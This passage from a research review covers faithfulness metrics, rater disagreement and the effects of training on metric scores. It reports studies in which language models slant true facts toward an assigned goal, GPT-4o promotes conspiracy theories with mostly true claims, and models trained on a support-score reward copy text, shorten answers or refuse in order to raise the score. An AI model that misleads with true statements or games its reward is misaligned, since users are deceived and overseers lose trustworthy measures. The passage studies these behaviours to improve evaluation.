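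Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may generate inferences that are irrelevant or reflect prejudice against minority groups. They suggest asking the model how confident it is in each inference and dropping or discounting the doubtful ones. If the model gives the four real inferences a confidence of 0.9 and the invented one 0.2, the accurate sentence scores 3.6/3.8, or 0.95. This works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely readers are to draw the inference. The research they cite instead examines how well models estimate whether their own outputs are correct.

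Using logic to check the inferences causes another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose a source says, "It is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%", and a summary copies the sentence exactly. Readers will infer that the Fed might also not raise rates. That inference is reasonable but not logically valid, so the summary would lose points despite matching its source. One solution would be to expand the source as well, and penalise only the inferences that readers would draw from the summary but not from the source.

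The paper reports no experiment, so nobody knows how often these problems would occur. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to rate how misleading claims were and compared the ratings with verdicts from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. At the chosen cutoff, the model correctly classified 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. This evidence is indirect because the model rated the claims instead of listing inferences, but a model that misclassifies so many true claims as misleading might also find too many bad implications in them.

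### Objections to the argument

One of three objections Chan and colleagues answer is that a fact-checker could keep the soundness test and add a second test for misleading claims. They reply that requiring a claim to pass both tests would reject reasonable claims that aren't logically valid, such as the claim that the Fed might not raise rates. Requiring it to pass only one would let through every claim that is sound but misleading. They are right about simple pass-or-fail combinations, but claim expansion would also reject reasonable claims that aren't logically valid, because it checks each inference with the same strict logic.

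Another objection is that people who spread misinformation don't need elaborate "or" and "if" sentences, since a plain false assertion is usually more persuasive. Chan and colleagues reply that automated systems could learn to produce such sentences to get past a logic-based filter. This is plausible for a model whose training rewards passing the filter, but they give no example.

The remaining objection is that fact-checkers could show users the full derivation and let them decide. The reply is that many users wouldn't read it, or wouldn't notice the misleading step if they did. Users who asked a language model to read it would again be relying on a model to recognise what people infer. This seems the strongest of the three replies, because every line of the derivation about French tariffs is correct and the misleading inference doesn't appear in it.

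### How public messages mislead

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, is the closest test of whether models can identify what readers infer. The dataset has 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated, 44% of them from politicians or candidates. One message uses accurate figures to show poverty falling under Trump and rising under Biden. It encourages readers to credit or blame each president's policies, but gives too little weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

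Each message has a label for how it misleads and descriptions of what readers would probably conclude and what the evidence supports. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted these annotations, and people checked them. Among the messages with an identified mechanism, 25% encouraged an unsupported inference, 23% exaggerated and 18% left out relevant information. Only 16% relied on fabricated or altered content. The rest put genuine material in the wrong context or attributed it to the wrong person.

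Yi then gave five models the claim and a short description of its context, but not the fact-check or the evidence. The models had to choose one of the six mechanisms or "not misleading", and describe what readers would probably conclude. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the seven labels.

| Model | Macro-F1 for mechanism | F1 for "not misleading" | Reader's conclusion fully matches |
|---|---|---|---|
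| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.393 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.383 | 0.179 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.333 | 0.031 | 93% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.206 | 0.184 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.170 | 0.052 | 84% |

The last column is encouraging for claim expansion, which depends on predicting what readers will conclude. But the task was easier than it looks, because the context sometimes reveals the implication. For a governor's post that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion, the context included that he was criticising Biden's economic policies and linked the debt to them. The reference conclusions also came from a model and its human checkers, not from a survey of readers.

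The low scores for mechanism are less surprising, since the models didn't have the evidence and so couldn't easily tell when a message omitted something important. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.463 for omission but 0.647 for exaggeration, which often shows in the wording.

The scores for "not misleading" are hard to interpret because only 63 messages clearly belong in that category. Even a model that labelled all 63 correctly would have an F1 of only about 0.55 if it also labelled 5% of the misleading messages "not misleading". The results give little idea of how often a model would wrongly label an ordinary, fair message as misleading. They also concern public discourse rather than the outputs of language models, which may mislead in different ways and usually come without a fact-checker's report.

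*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares interpretations more directly. It contrasts what a news preview (a headline and image) suggests with what the full article supports, and trains a model on the difference. This 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 235-billion-parameter model at detecting misleading omissions and rewriting headlines to correct them. Comparing interpretations also avoids penalising a copied sentence, because the copy and the original suggest the same thing.

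### Language models that mislead with true statements

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether language models slant true information when an institution has something to gain. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against it. Twelve model configurations summarised the same facts twice. One prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join a health plan. Neither prompt told the model to mislead.

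When the models had a goal, they still kept nearly all the facts, including 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, but they presented them differently. To measure order, the researchers paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and recorded which came first. With a goal, the share of pairs with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The researchers also had a small language model rate the wording of each fact as +1 if it helped the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it hurt. The average rating rose by 0.20, and it rose for all twelve configurations.

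In the health plan example, the neutral summary gives the family's maximum yearly cost as $8,900 and warns that this is high. The other summary says "just $8,900" and presents the lack of ordinary out-of-network cover as an "emergency safety net". A claim checker would find support for the $8,900 and have no reason to flag "just". It might flag the summary's additional claim that the restriction keeps premiums low, which does not appear in the facts.

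To check that these scores reflected what readers noticed, two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries for the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pairs, without knowing which summary was which. They found that the goal-driven summary gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgements on the high-scoring pairs, compared with 14% on the low-scoring ones. Many summaries therefore seemed fair to a reader even in the pairs scored as most slanted. The comparison between prompts is also imperfect, because only the neutral prompt told the models to use nothing but the provided facts.

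In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. In one experiment, the instructions also required accurate and truthful arguments. Participants whose chatbot argued for the theory still came to believe it more, by an average of 4.55 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points without the truthfulness instruction.

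When the truthful chatbot argued for the conspiracy theories, an automated fact-checker gave its claims an average accuracy score of 85.6 out of 100. The fact-checker rated only 5.9% of the claims as clearly false, but rated 91% of the theories as false. Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. A metric that averages over claims measures only local truth.

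True statements probably account for much of the persuasion, since belief still rose by 5.12 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, though the few false claims may account for some of it. The researchers call this use of true statements paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines as "presenting literally true statements intended to mislead".

The truthfulness instruction still cut the effect by nearly two-thirds, partly because the model didn't argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before.

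### What honesty tests measure

Honesty tests for models mostly check for lies. Research on lie detectors commonly uses the definition quoted in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), that an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark with more than 1,500 examples, follows a similar idea. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it first elicits what a model believes and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie.

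A speaker can deceive someone and still pass a test that checks whether her statements contradict her beliefs. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an older example in which Mary's new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. Her reply doesn't contradict anything she believes, so it would pass the test unless the grader recognised the implied "no".

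Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty in speech requires following Grice's whole cooperative principle, not just the maxim of quality. Mary breaks the maxim of quantity by giving less information than the question calls for. By this standard, an honesty test would have to consider what a model left out and what its listener would conclude.

Few tests check for statements that are true but misleading. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 benchmarks related to deception. All of them tested for made-up content, and 18% tested for omission. Only three touched on technically true statements that mislead, and none made these its main subject. The researchers suggest such tests are rare because testing for omission requires deciding what the model should have said, and testing for misleading truths requires judging what people would infer. *JANUS*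 came out two months later and fills part of this gap. Its comparison of existing benchmarks lists FActScore and MASK as not covering omission or framing.

Developers' reports seem to have the same gap. The honesty section of a system card from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has headings for factual hallucinations, false premises, MASK and input hallucinations, but none for true but misleading statements.

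A better test would also specify the model's role. People expect an enrolment specialist to promote a health plan, so they may give less weight to "just $8,900" from one, but they would reasonably object to it from an independent adviser. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that the social roles of AI systems are often unclear, so it is also unclear how much information a system should volunteer. In *JANUS*, the family reading the summary might not know that the model that wrote it had instructions to increase enrolment.

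## When human raters disagree about what a text implies

Researchers test metrics against human raters, who don't always agree with each other. One short story describes what seems to be an alien abduction, but mentions only "strange figures". A model's summary calls them aliens. Many readers accept this summary, while others point out that the story never identifies the figures. Whether a metric rates the summary as faithful or unfaithful, some readers will disagree with the rating.

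The example comes from *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Raters might disagree about a summary like this because one read carelessly, which better raters or a second reading can fix. They might also understand the story the same way but differ on how much support a claim needs. Both may believe that the figures are aliens, while only one thinks a summary may say so. Clearer instructions would resolve that. But sometimes the text itself is ambiguous, so careful raters with identical instructions can still disagree. The film *Inception* ends with a spinning top that will fall only if the hero is back in the real world, and it cuts off before showing whether the top falls. Instructions to raters can't establish whether "The top is about to fall" is true.

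### How often raters disagree about stories

Subbiah and colleagues used StorySumm, a dataset of 32 amateur stories from Reddit, each with summaries by three language models. They treated every sentence of a summary as a claim and asked three paid annotators whether it was faithful to the story. To test whether the annotators disagreed because the summaries were written by models, they had three computer science students write 15 summaries, containing 108 claims. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the students' claims and 73% of the models' claims for the same stories, a difference that was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to write debatable claims about as often as models do.

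Two of the researchers read the annotators' explanations and sorted the debatable claims into four types. One of their prompts has a made-up story that helps to illustrate them. Shelly's dog almost eats an injured squirrel, so she takes the squirrel home in her pocket and later gets a vet's advice on nursing it back to health. The prompt lists several debatable summary sentences, which seem to fit the types as follows:

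| Type | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Uses a word that could mean something different from the story's | The dog's "prey drive is activated" |
| Detail | Assumes a small detail | The squirrel is "little" and "fluffy" |
| Causation | Leaves out an important step | Shelly "figures out" how to nurse the squirrel |
| Explicit | States what the story implies or leaves open | The strange figures are aliens |

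In the models' summaries, wording was the most common type and "explicit" the rarest, so most disputes arose from how the model phrased something, and few from ambiguity that the story's author intended. Many were probably about how much support a summary's claims need from the story. For example, hardly anyone would deny that a squirrel is fluffy, but raters can differ over whether a summary may say so when the story doesn't.

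To test whether these types cause disagreement, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rewrite claims to add or remove them. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the claims written to be objective and 27% of those written to be subjective. Three people answering yes or no by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time, so unanimous agreement on the subjective claims was close to chance. Even 56% is low for claims that were supposed to have a clear answer. The researchers attribute much of the remaining disagreement to annotator error, so carelessness seems to be common even among annotators who passed a screening test.

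### The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric

Instead of requiring a yes-or-no verdict on a debatable claim, Subbiah and colleagues propose measuring how much it would have to change to become clear. Their Ambiguity Rewrite Metric (ARM) works like this:

1. A language model receives the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary.
2. The prompt tells the model to rewrite the sentence if it contradicts the story or has any of the four types of ambiguity, changing as little as possible. The model should repeat clear, accurate sentences and general commentary unchanged.
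3. A program compares the two versions. The sentence passes if it is unchanged and fails otherwise.
4. For a finer score, the program counts how many words the model added, removed or replaced. It can also count the separate problems listed in the model's explanation.

For example, changing "Aliens abduct the narrator" to "Strange figures abduct the narrator" replaces one word and adds another, so the distance between the versions is 2.

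ARM detects debatable claims only slightly better than a direct question does, as measured by balanced accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ARM scored 69% against the researchers' own labels, compared with 66% when they gave the same model some examples and asked whether each claim was objective. ARM's macro-F1 was lower (0.53 against 0.62). It also rewrote 341 of the 568 sentences, far more than the annotators disagreed on.

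The rewrites were more successful. Annotators saw either an original claim or its rewrite, and all three agreed on 36% of the originals and 57% of the rewrites. When they compared both versions, they preferred the rewrite 77% of the time. This test used a simpler prompt that asked the model to rewrite only subjective elements. It was also small, since the published percentages fit a sample of 44 originals and 47 rewrites.

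Some of the gain probably came from correcting mistakes. At least two of the three annotators accepted 89% of the rewrites but only 20% of the originals. If the originals had been balanced between two readings, annotators should have accepted about half of them.

The rewriting that improves agreement can also hide what a story implies. "Strange figures" is safer than "aliens", but someone who reads only the rewritten summary may not realise that the story is about an alien abduction. The researchers acknowledge that stating an implied meaning may be acceptable in a summary that is supposed to interpret the story, but they still prompt the model to rewrite conclusions that the story leaves ambiguous and reasonable details that it doesn't state. In the party example, a model following this prompt might change "She declined" to "She said she was too tired", although almost every reader accepts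 the original.

Irony makes this worse. If a summary of the blizzard call correctly reports that the weather was terrible, a rewrite that keeps to the driver's words would misleadingly report that he called it lovely.

An earlier study, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), rewarded interpretation instead. Nine writers rated language models' summaries of 25 unpublished stories they had written. One rating was for analysis, and its top score was for summaries that conveyed themes, feelings or interpretations the writer had hoped to communicate. A writer can say what a story was meant to imply, although readers may reasonably take something else from it. Scores from LLM judges and other automatic metrics correlated poorly with the writers' ratings, but the models in the study are now old.

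### Errors that raters miss together

High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) describes a story whose narrator asks a woman to be his valentine. She says yes, and he tells the reader, "Her heart was mine." He then kills her, cuts out her heart and eats it. A model's summary says that he "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". Annotators who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed this error, although it is obvious once someone points it out. The story is unambiguous by the end, but readers have to go back and reinterpret "Her heart was mine", which they first understood figuratively.

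The results depended heavily on who the annotators were. Groups of four people labeled the 96 summaries, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four accepted it. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, accepted 97% of the summaries, freelancers from Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers themselves accepted 45%.

The researchers then compared three ways of collecting labels:

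- Three Upwork annotators labelled each sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers labelled whole summaries separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a shared verdict. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three other Upwork annotators read the list before giving a verdict.

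When the team combined the results of all three methods, 60 of the 96 summaries turned out to be unfaithful. The sentence-by-sentence annotators had found only 35 of them, even though their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, which most researchers would take as a sign of excellent labels. Those annotators found two unfaithful summaries that both other methods missed, the researchers found four, and the method with GPT-4's suggestions found six.

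GPT-4's suggestions also led annotators to label correct statements as errors. In one story, Margaret curses a man, and his daughter Hope suffers as a result. GPT-4 suggested that it was wrong to call Hope a victim, and the annotators agreed because Margaret had technically cursed the father. The researchers removed such cases by hand.

They advise using several groups of annotators and several methods. Labelling each sentence works well when precision matters. When finding every error matters more, they recommend adding a method like the one that uses GPT-4's suggestions and then reviewing its results.

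Incomplete labels can make a metric look as good as an expert. The best metric the researchers tested had GPT-4 check each claim in a summary separately. Measured against the sentence-by-sentence annotators' labels, its balanced accuracy was 67%, close to the researchers' own 69%. Against the combined labels, the metric scored 65% and the researchers scored 86%. The second comparison favours the researchers, because their verdicts helped determine the combined labels, but it still shows how much the apparent tie depended on the choice of labels.

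The combined labels count a summary as unfaithful if either the sentence-by-sentence annotators or the researchers found an error. This makes sense for errors that one group overlooked, but when the groups differ over how much inference to allow, the stricter group's judgment always prevails. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* later labelled most of StorySumm's unfaithful claims as subjective too, so some of the 60 summaries may be debatable rather than wrong. FaithBench does give questionable passages a separate label, though its annotators agreed much less once they had to identify them.

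### When raters have to choose one label

Even a single rater may think a claim could reasonably count as either faithful or unfaithful. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the item lacks context or the instructions don't fully define what raters should look for. Most rating forms still require one answer (forced choice). The alternative is a response set, in which the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

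Suppose ten people rate the claim that aliens abducted the narrator, and two LLM judges each rate it ten times. The first three columns of numbers show the raters' and judges' response sets, and the last shows how often each answers "faithful" when forced to choose.

| | Only "faithful" | Only "unfaithful" | Both reasonable | "Faithful" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
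| Judge A | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Judge B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The four undecided people all choose "unfaithful" when forced, perhaps because it seems safer. The human label is therefore "unfaithful", by seven votes to three. Judge A gives the same split and looks perfect, while Judge B looks wrong because it usually answers "faithful".

The response sets reverse this result. Seven of the ten people consider "faithful" reasonable, and seven consider "unfaithful" reasonable. The corresponding shares are 0.3 and 0.7 for Judge A, and 0.7 and 0.7 for Judge B. Guerdan and colleagues measure the difference by squaring the gap for each answer and adding the results:

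Judge A: (0.3 − 0.7)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0.16

Judge B: (0.7 − 0.7)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0

If a developer wants to keep every claim that at least half of readers would find acceptable, this claim should stay. But comparing the judges by forced choice would have led the developer to pick Judge A, which would remove the claim, over Judge B, which would keep it.

The problem isn't visible in the forced-choice votes alone, because seven people who firmly rejected the claim would have produced the same split. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that many different response sets are consistent with the same forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

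They also compared nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including checking the factual consistency of summaries. A judge chosen for its forced-choice agreement with humans could perform as much as 31% worse than one chosen with response sets, because the LLMs differed widely in how they resolved doubtful cases. But the existing human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets under a range of assumptions. The 31% is therefore an estimate of the worst case, and for some tasks both methods picked the same judge.

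The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, the researchers recommend collecting response sets. Developers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect response sets for a small sample of the same items and use the paired ratings to estimate the remaining response sets. In the simulations, this worked almost as well with 100 paired ratings. Developers who have only forced choices should compare the judge with the full split of votes instead of the majority label, although this wouldn't have helped in the alien example, where Judge A matches the split exactly.

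For implied meaning, a clear standard for what counts as supported would also reduce some of the disagreement. If the instructions allowed any inference that an ordinary reader would draw, the four undecided raters might all have chosen "faithful". The standard wouldn't help with the spinning top, where raters would still need a way to record that both answers are reasonable.

### Averaging bias in whole-summary labels

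Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the human labels in four widely used benchmarks follow this rule. They suspected that people often accept a summary when most of it is right.

Five small and medium-sized open models scored each summary sentence 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. If a summary's three sentences score 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The minimum represents the strict rule, while the mean gives credit for the two faithful sentences. If people follow the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, human labels should correlate more closely with the minimum than with the mean. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models.

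| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Models for which the mean fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries the benchmarks label faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. This is good evidence that labels for whole summaries miss errors. It is less clear that they miss errors because people average across a summary's sentences.

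The models' own mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean. In a three-sentence summary, a single false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes their test could tolerate and estimated each model's error rate from 25 hand-labelled summaries per benchmark. For AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5% and the estimates were between 12% and 16%, but with so few summaries, the margin of error for every model extended past the limit.

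The test also assumes that the labels record raters' overall impressions, which isn't true of all of them. HaluEval, which has the largest gap for Qwen3-32B, labels existing reference summaries as faithful and altered versions of them as hallucinated. Many of the AggreFact labels come from annotators who marked individual errors or judged individual claims, so an error they missed is more likely to be an oversight than a sign of averaging.

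Raters who apply a lenient standard of support could produce the same pattern. If a rater accepts a reasonable inference that the models mark as unsupported, the minimum falls to 0 while the mean stays high. The mean will then match the rater's label better, even if the rater checked every sentence.

A follow-up experiment avoids some of these problems. It used two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences, and it split each sentence into about five smaller claims. The mean claim score fitted the human labels better than the minimum in all ten comparisons. The researchers also reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but all five models had faulted, and confirmed nine errors. One was a wrong resolution number, which the annotator had probably overlooked. Another was the word "rare", which a summary applied to a genetic disorder without support from the source. An annotator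 could have noticed this and considered it harmless. In a third, the summary stated that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

When human labels miss errors, a metric that finds those errors can score lower than one that doesn't. Suppose a benchmark has 100 summaries, of which 60 have no errors, 20 have one error each and 20 have several. People label the first two groups faithful and the last unfaithful. A metric that catches every error accepts only 60 of the 80 summaries labelled faithful and rejects all 20 labelled unfaithful, so its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. A metric that rejects only the summaries with several errors scores 100%. SummaC could benefit in this way because it averages its sentence scores.

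Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement with such labels measures how closely a metric resembles human raters, not how well it applies the strict definition. Benchmark designers could reduce this problem by having people label each sentence and then applying the strict rule, although the StorySumm annotators missed many errors even then. They could also have a reviewer reread each case where a metric and a label disagree before counting it against the metric. The reviewer should record whether the rater overlooked something, applied a different standard of support, or chose one of two reasonable readings, because only the first means the metric was right and the label wrong.

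## What happens when these metrics are used to train and select models

Developers also use metric scores to decide what a model learns from and which of its outputs to keep, so a metric's errors affect the text that models produce. If a metric scores literal wording higher, training or filtering with it should make a model's output more literal, even where readers would prefer an idiom.

### How a biased score favours literal wording

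"He only cleans his apartment once in a blue moon" means he hardly ever cleans it. The idiom dataset compiled by Marmonier and colleagues includes two French translations of the sentence. The literal one ends "une fois dans une lune bleue", which isn't a French idiom. The idiomatic one ends "tous les 36 du mois" ("on the 36th of every month"). Suppose a metric biased towards literal translations gives the literal one 0.78 and the idiomatic one 0.70.

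A developer who keeps only training examples that score at least 0.75 will discard the idiomatic version. A system that generates both versions and outputs the higher-scoring one will choose the version with the blue moon.

The metric can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each output with the others in its group:

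advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group has two copies of each French version, the average score is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the literal versions get +1 and the idiomatic ones get −1. If the scores were 0.71 and 0.70, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. Even a slight bias can therefore have a large effect when the outputs are otherwise equally good.

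Choosing among many candidates also magnifies a metric's bias. If 5% of a system's translations are literal, a pair of candidates will include a literal one about 10% of the time, but a set of 128 will include one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²⁸). A metric that reliably prefers literal wording would then pick a literal translation from the larger set nearly every time.

### Translation models trained on metric scores

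To make training data for its TranslateGemma models, Google generated 128 candidate translations per source text and used MetricX-24 to select the best. According to the Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google then trained the models by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including one from the largest MetricX-24 model. Another reward came from an LLM judge that penalised passages a native speaker wouldn't have written, which should discourage literal translation. MetricX-24 is also one of the few metrics that scored idiomatic translations above literal ones in the idiom tests, so TranslateGemma is a weak test of literality bias.

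Professional translators marked errors in translations by the largest TranslateGemma model and the original Gemma 3 in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma had fewer error points in seven pairs, about the same in two, and more in Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. For English to German, the error score on MetricX, which was used as a reward in training, fell from 1.63 to 1.19, but the human error score was 2.2 for the original model and 2.3 for the trained one. The two comparisons used different test sets, but they suggest that people may not notice an improvement on the metric used as a reward. The team didn't publish separate results for literal wording.

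Other researchers have trained models with metrics that have a clearer bias. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) compares rewards based on word overlap, learned metrics such as CometKiwi, and both together. In *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats* (2026), Agarwal, He and colleagues trained two small models to translate Chinese and Hindi idioms into English. One of their rewards was the 2022 CometKiwi model, which had favoured literal translations in all nine languages of the idiom study.

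The models' average score rose by about 13 points out of 100 after this training, although the idiom translations should have got worse if the bias had carried over directly. Adding a penalty to the reward for similarity to the idiom's literal meaning hardly increased the gain (13.6 points, compared with 13.2 without the penalty).

This is evidence against a simple version of the mechanism, but it has weaknesses. No humans rated the translations, and two of the five scores in the average came from the same COMET models that supplied the rewards. The other three compared the translations with references, so some of the improvement is probably real. The models also translated poorly at first, scoring below 2 out of 5 with an LLM judge. A biased metric can still improve a weak model a lot, because it only has to score a roughly correct translation higher than a wrong one.

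*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the harm might appear only later. It proves that a translation system can almost never be both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural, where "natural" means that its output is statistically indistinguishable from text originally written in the target language. For example, "My teacher is nice" is a natural translation of "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" but omits that the teacher is a woman. Writing "my female teacher" would keep this information but sound odd. A weak system can become more accurate and more natural at once, but a system near the limit can improve in one respect only by getting worse in the other.

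The human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition fit this pattern. Unbabel's system, which Flamich and colleagues describe as clearly optimised for COMET, led the automatic rankings, but human raters preferred other systems. It scored well for accuracy and less well for fluency. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing the expected harm in human ratings, but it concerns only one system, and there was no otherwise identical version trained without COMET for comparison. The weaker fluency score also doesn't establish that the translations were too literal, because text can be unnatural for other reasons.

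Literal wording may have other causes too. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) traces it to supervised training, in which models imitate example translations. A model trained this way could already be too literal before reward-based training begins.

None of these experiments measured whether people found a model's translations more literal after training on COMET or MetricX, so the effect is only inferred from the metrics' biases. A direct test would train the same model with two rewards that differ in literality bias, then have translators compare the results. Marmonier and colleagues, in their study of translation and revision, built an index that could extend such a test to many languages. It combines six measures, such as how closely a translation follows the source's grammar. By this index, human translations were less literal than those of all eight systems tested, though recent LLMs had narrowed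 the gap.

### Support scores that reward copying

For answers based on retrieved passages, developers can use the share of supported sentences as a reward. Pham and colleagues show experimentally that this reward changes how models write. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported, while one in the model's own words might not be. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the model Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as its copied ones. The reward is:

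support score = a + c × (s − a)

Suppose 90% of the sentences a model writes in its own words are supported, compared with 98% of the sentences it copies. The model scores 0.90 if it copies nothing and 0.98 if it copies everything, so it can raise its score by copying more, without becoming any more reliable in its own words.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward alone, then added a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, and then replaced that penalty with one for copying. The table gives results on ASQA. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

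| Training | Support score | Words copied | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support score only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

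All three versions raised the support score, but the answers got worse. The model trained on the support score alone wrote very short, mostly copied answers. Adding a penalty for copying made it refuse most questions.

Ordinary GRPO gives a whole answer one advantage, so a copied or empty sentence gets the same advantage as the good sentences around it. Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if it is empty, if at least half its words are copied in runs of five or more, or if the checker puts the probability that it is supported, p, at 0.5 or less. Otherwise its credit is 1 + log₂ p, so a sentence with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.26 and one with 0.9 gets 0.85. ASC then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question.

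The team tested four models on five sets of questions. In the median case, ASC reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B on 250 requests for explanations, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. In 75 blind comparisons, people preferred the ASC answer 22 times and the original model's answer 12 times, and had no preference in the rest.

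LLM judges and human annotators both preferred ASC's answers to those from training with a drift penalty, but ASC had the lower average support score (90.6% versus 92.7%). A developer who chose between the two by support score would have picked the worse one.

The experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run. ASC also refuses less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. It doesn't solve the problem of implied meaning, because it relies on the same kind of support checker. If the checker rejects "Johnny is their son", the sentence gets no credit, just like an invented detail. "The driver says the weather is lovely" could get full credit, since it is supported and its wording differs slightly from the driver's.

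### Correct answers that earn no reward

Models that learn to solve mathematics problems usually get a reward of 1 if a program matches their answer to a reference and 0 otherwise. In the *TinyV* audit mentioned earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers one such program had rejected were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two LLMs agreed, and a manual check of 200 of these answers found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

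False rejections matter most on hard problems. If every answer in a GRPO group gets 0, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, the program checking the model's answers found no correct answer for about 50% of problems, while an LLM checking them found none for only 35%. So for roughly 15% of problems, the model had produced a correct answer but got no credit.

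TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the program rejects, which adds about 6% to training time. The table shows the accuracy of two models trained with and without it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, program only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
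| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

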